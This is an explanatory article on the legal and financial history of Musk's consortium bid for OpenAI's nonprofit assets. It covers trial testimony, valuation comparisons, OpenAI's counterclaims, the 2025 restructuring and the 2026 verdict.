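Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, gave a third account at trial, and it came out largely by accident. Before the trial, Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about xAI's business, Grok and the bid. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March, granted the request in part. She considered Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue, and she did not exclude the testimony and exhibits attached to his request. But she would not allow "a mini-trial about xAI". Her reasons did not address the bid separately, so the lawyers had no clear rule on how far they could go into it.

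On 30 April 2026, Savitt asked Musk about gathering investors for the bid. Musk answered, "They were trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them" (Courthouse News). According to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026), Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during this cross-examination, which let the other side pursue wide-ranging evidence about the bid that would normally be off limits.

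Birchall testified next. Musk's lawyer had nearly finished questioning him when somebody passed the lawyer a note, and the lawyer asked whether Birchall was familiar with the bid. The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* gives the fullest account of what followed. Birchall said a lawyer working with Musk's side had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit got proper value for its assets. He understood that Altman was on both sides of that negotiation and was trying to discount the assets. He said the consortium had therefore made a "market bid", which the attorney general would need to consider.

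OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked how much of this Birchall had learned from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall said he would find it hard to separate the two. Wilson moved to strike the testimony. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early and questioned Birchall herself.

He told the judge that he had called each of the prospective investors, people with whom Musk's circle had longstanding relationships, and then passed them on to lawyers. The total was the only number mentioned in those calls. He said he had got it from the legal team, not from Musk, and did not remember who had chosen it. He could not recall anyone besides Toberoff working on the analysis, nor did he remember discussing the bid with Musk. The judge told him that he "must have been very convincing" but was "not very convincing today." She struggled to see how he could have helped to raise such a sum and remember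 so little.

At a deposition before the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had objected to questions about the bid, saying that legal privilege protected the answers because they involved confidential communications with lawyers. Birchall now said that the bid was strictly a business deal, which privilege would not normally protect. OpenAI had therefore had little chance to investigate what Musk's side was now telling the jury. When the judge asked who had written the note, Toberoff eventually stood up and took responsibility.

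The next day she said she would strike the testimony because Birchall had no personal knowledge of the bid (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). Witnesses may generally testify only to what they know first-hand, and Birchall was repeating what lawyers had told him. She also criticised Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony and for being slow to admit his role (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*).

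The jury could not rely on the testimony once it was struck, but the judge did not find it false. Part of it fits an earlier document, in which Toberoff asked both attorneys general for competitive bidding five weeks before the bid, much as Birchall described. Birchall's account leaves largely open how the price was set. The lawyers could have used leaked financial figures, as the letter implies, and Musk could have suggested a number to them without Birchall knowing.

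Birchall's explanation of the bid's purpose is more revealing, but it doesn't clearly support either side. The consortium may have been willing to pay, and wanted both to buy the assets and to show the attorney general what they were worth. But it may also have only wanted to show him a large number, which would have required neither the money nor a careful valuation.

### Comparing the price with OpenAI's valuation

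Many reports described the bid as an offer to buy OpenAI, which made the price look low. Investors had valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, $59.6 billion more than the bid. By February 2025 they were discussing valuations of up to $300 billion, about three times the bid.

Those valuations cover the whole company, including Microsoft's and the employees' interests. The consortium was bidding only for what the nonprofit owned, so it is fairer to compare the bid with the value of the nonprofit's share. Outsiders could only estimate that share. The table below uses 25%, the lowest figure in press reports, and 50%, Loui's upper limit.

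| Nonprofit's assumed share | Value at $157 billion | Bid compared with that | Value at $300 billion | Bid compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $39.25 billion | 148% higher | $75 billion | 30% higher |
| 50% | $78.5 billion | 24% higher | $150 billion | 35% lower |

Half of OpenAI at the $157 billion valuation, plus a 24% premium for control, comes to about $97 billion. So does a quarter of it at the $300 billion valuation, plus a 30% premium. Both premiums are within the usual range. The consortium gave neither calculation as its basis, and the nonprofit's share was so uncertain that many other prices could be justified in a similar way. Still, $97.375 billion was a defensible price, even if someone chose it as a joke.

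A fixed percentage is also a crude way to value a claim on profits above a cap. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $300 billion of a company's lifetime profits and a charity gets the rest. The company has an 80% chance of making $200 billion and a 20% chance of making $1 trillion. The investors' expected share is $220 billion and the charity's is $140 billion. If the chance of making $1 trillion falls to 10%, the investors' expected share falls to $210 billion, but the charity's halves to $70 billion. Two buyers could therefore nearly agree on the value of the investors' stakes and still differ by a factor of two on the nonprofit's, even before adding anything for control.

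The $300 billion also included money that OpenAI had not yet received. SoftBank was discussing an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new cash. Half of $260 billion is $130 billion, still a third more than Musk's group offered.

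## From rejection to verdict: what became of the bid

By 12 February 2025, two days after Toberoff sent the letter, both sides were arguing about it in court. OpenAI told Gonzalez Rogers that the bid contradicted Musk's lawsuit. In the suit, he was asking her to hold that a charity's assets can't be "transferred away" for "private gain", as Ghaffary and Metz (2025) reported in *'OpenAI is not for sale'*. The bid would have transferred everything OpenAI, Inc. owned to his AI company and a group of private investors.

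Musk's lawyers answered that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion to a for-profit. If the conversion went ahead, they argued, the charity should receive what an outside buyer would pay.

### Opposing a sale while bidding in it

The position is consistent as a statement of preferences. Someone can oppose a town's sale of its park and still offer a good price in case the council sells it anyway. Lawyers often argue in the alternative this way. Charity law also permits the position because it allows a sale at fair market value. If Musk's complaint was that OpenAI's leaders were underpaying, a high bid supported it.

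Musk also alleged that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had solicited his donations by promising that OpenAI would put people over profit, and had then built a for-profit business. A sale at full price would not have remedied that, because the consortium would have been another group of profit-seeking owners.

The injunction Musk sought worsened the conflict. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from "transferring any material assets" of the nonprofit or its subsidiaries, including intellectual property, during the case. His proposed wording had no exception for a sale at a fair price or a sale to him. If she had granted the request in full, OpenAI could not have sold to the consortium unless she changed the order.

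The two requests are compatible only if the bid was a fallback in case the injunction failed. That plan is plausible because the 4 February hearing had gone poorly for Musk on irreparable harm. But Toberoff's letter did not describe the offer as a fallback, and Musk's public statement on 10 February was about what he would do with OpenAI after buying it. His side stated the condition only after the bid was public and OpenAI's lawyers had started using it against him.

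The offer to withdraw also indicates that Musk probably wanted to stop the restructuring more than he wanted to buy the assets. The trade would have stopped the restructuring without needing the judge, but it would have given him none of the assets. That doesn't show the bid was fake, because he could have been willing to pay if the board refused the trade.

### The board's refusal

Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, had already said the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what served that mission. The board formally turned down the bid on 14 February. Taylor announced that it had "unanimously rejected Mr. Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition" and that any reorganisation would strengthen the nonprofit.

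In the refusal letter to Toberoff, which TheWrap quoted, OpenAI's lawyer wrote that Musk's court filing had added material new conditions, which showed that the offer was "not a bid at all". The lawyer also wrote that even the original proposal did not serve OpenAI's mission.

The first reason is weaker. Musk's lawyers had stated a condition for withdrawing the offer, not for completing the purchase, and a bidder can withdraw a non-binding letter at any time. The condition also changed little for a board that wanted to keep the assets where they were, since Musk would then have had nothing to buy. It mattered only because this board planned to refuse Musk and restructure anyway. The second reason was enough on its own, given the board's duty to the mission.

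It is harder to judge how carefully the directors considered the offer. Altman had publicly rejected it within hours. OpenAI said in its later counterclaims that the board met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses, heard briefings from senior employees and prepared for Musk to escalate. All of this took place within four days. OpenAI had reason to describe the review as thorough, because a charity's board should consider a serious offer and because OpenAI was claiming the cost of the review as damage.

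Taylor had also dealt with Musk as a buyer in 2022, when he chaired Twitter's board. Musk signed a binding contract to buy the company, tried to get out of it, and completed the purchase only after Twitter sued. The letter of intent would not have given OpenAI's board a contract like that to enforce.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but said it still could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. The letter of intent ended under its own terms when the board refused, but the attorneys general still had the bid amount in their files.

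On 4 March Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction, calling it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, but offered an early trial on his core claims, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI sued back. It brought two claims against Musk and xAI, and left the other investors out.

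The first claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. OpenAI alleged that the bid was unfair because Musk meant it to weaken a competitor's ability to raise money, which it said went against the policy of the antitrust laws even if it broke none of them. It alleged that the bid was fraudulent because Musk led the public to believe he wanted to buy the assets when he wanted to disrupt the company. On this claim, OpenAI asked for restitution and an order against further similar conduct.

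The second claim was for interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. A company bringing such a claim in California has to show that the defendant knew of the relationships, intentionally disrupted them and caused the company a loss. The defendant's conduct must also have been wrongful for some reason other than the interference itself, since competitors routinely take each other's customers and investors. OpenAI relied on its first claim to show this, so if the bid was neither unfair nor fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law, the second claim fails too. The advantage of the second claim was that it allowed damages, including punitive damages, though OpenAI named no sum.

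Both claims depend heavily on what Musk intended. OpenAI's evidence was mostly the missing proof of financing, the unexplained price and Ron Baron's remarks on television.

To show harm, OpenAI said it had paid advisers to evaluate the bid and used up employees' time. That harm is concrete and easy to prove, but small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI was vaguer about investors, writing that the bid had made those relationships "more costly and burdensome" and "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital. On 31 March, nine days before it filed, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, so the bid had not scared investors away. They might still have asked for better terms because of it, but OpenAI gave no example.

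OpenAI said Musk had fired more than 6,000 Twitter employees, about 80% of the workforce, within six months of taking over that company, which could reasonably worry OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI alleged the disruption to its employees and customers only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't yet have direct evidence, and it did not identify any employee who had left or any customer who had stopped buying.

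OpenAI also complained that Musk had interfered with the valuation of the nonprofit's interest. This injury is awkward to claim because the nonprofit was one of the three OpenAI entities bringing the case, and a higher valuation would have given it more at the expense of investors and employees. OpenAI answered that the bid could impair its ability to pursue its mission free of harassment. That may be right, but it is a different injury from paying the nonprofit too much.

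### Musk's defence and the August 2025 ruling

In May, Musk asked the judge to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims. His lawyers argued that he was being sued over protected communications with government officials and opposing counsel, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025).

One was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. It is based on the First Amendment right to petition the government, and it generally protects people from liability for lobbying officials or going to court, even when they do it to hurt a competitor. Toberoff's letters to the attorneys general fit this description well. The doctrine has an exception for "sham" petitions, where someone uses the process itself to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

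The other was California's litigation privilege, which covers statements people make in connection with a lawsuit, in most cases even malicious ones. Toberoff had emailed the letter of intent to the law firm defending OpenAI against Musk, so his side could describe it as a message between opposing lawyers.

Neither protection applies nearly as well to a newspaper interview. On 12 August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead. She found that Musk's media statements promoting the bid were far enough removed from courthouse advocacy to fall outside the litigation privilege (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). Musk's legal exposure therefore came from the publicity. If Toberoff had sent the letter to Wachtell and told no one else, OpenAI would have had a much harder case to bring. In the same ruling, she dismissed Musk's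 racketeering claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025).

The judge concluded only that OpenAI's allegations were legally sufficient, according to Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. She did not find that the bid was a sham. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. OpenAI would still have had to prove at trial that Musk never meant to buy.

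### How the restructuring ended

By then OpenAI had changed the plan the bid had targeted. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In September it said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. It completed the restructuring on 28 October.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

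The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice added the conditions that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, and that a committee of the foundation be able to stop the release of a model. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on those terms. Bonta also agreed not to oppose the deal, after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with his office. Their decisions not to object did not certify that the price was right, but both attorneys general could have challenged it in court and chose not to.

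The stake was worth about a third more than the $97.375 billion that Musk's group had offered, and the foundation kept the control that the group wanted to buy. On those figures, the charity did better by refusing. But they somewhat overstate the gain, because the group was offering cash, while the foundation has shares in a single private company. It could not quickly sell those shares for $130 billion, and their value depends on OpenAI's continued success.

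Most of the gain also came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation after the bid:

| Valuation of OpenAI | Value of a 26% stake | Compared with the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | $40.8 billion | 58% lower |
| $300 billion (March 2025) | $78 billion | 20% lower |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | 34% higher |

Seven weeks after the bid, investors accepted a valuation at which the same stake would have been worth less than Musk's offer. The directors could not have known in February that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion by October. The valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). A 26% stake would then have been worth more than $220 billion, though the foundation's percentage shrinks when OpenAI issues shares to new investors.

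Whether the bid got the charity a better deal depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. The nonprofit's 26% stake is hardly an improvement on the 25% or more reported in October 2024. Compared with the $30 billion under discussion in late January 2025, its share rose by at least a third and may have more than doubled.

The larger change was that the nonprofit kept control, and the bid is only one of several possible causes. The attorneys general were already reviewing the plan, Encode and other nonprofits were campaigning against the loss of control, and Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial. The bid could have added to that pressure by making it harder for the board to justify giving up control for less than Musk's group had offered. Neither attorney general has said the bid influenced the outcome, which would look much the same if they had acted only to protect the mission.

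### The verdict

Two of the 26 claims in Musk's lawsuit were left for the jury trial after he dropped his fraud claims days before it began, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound.

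On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations gives claimants a fixed period to sue, usually starting when they know, or should know, enough to bring the case. The jurors decided that Musk had known enough to sue years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. The related claim against Microsoft also failed.

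Because Musk filed his claims too late, the jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the founding mission. They also decided nothing about the bid. Musk made it six months after filing the federal suit, so it had no bearing on whether he had sued in time, and the jury made no finding on OpenAI's counterclaims.

Musk said within hours that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Free Press Journal, he posted that the only question was "WHEN they did it". That was close to the question he had just lost on, and it is difficult to reopen because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. If the appeal succeeded, it would revive his claims about the charity, but he would still have to answer OpenAI's claims about the bid.

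Those counterclaims remained unresolved after the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers had split the case, and both sides turned to a possible second phase on Musk's antitrust claims, which Swift (2026) discussed in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*. By 1 July she had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, as mediator. According to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), the mediation covered the antitrust claims, any "counterclaims" and everything else without a final judgment. That is broad enough to include the sham-bid claims, which no jury had tried by then.

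OpenAI has less reason to pursue its claims against Musk than it had in April 2025. It has completed the restructuring it accused him of trying to disrupt, and the losses it can document most easily are advisers' fees and staff time. It may now gain more by giving up the claims in exchange for Musk dropping his antitrust case. If the two sides settle on those terms, no court will rule on whether the bid was real.

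They are due to meet in another court first, in a case separate from the dispute over the bid. In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is to hear a suit in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple settled in September 2026.
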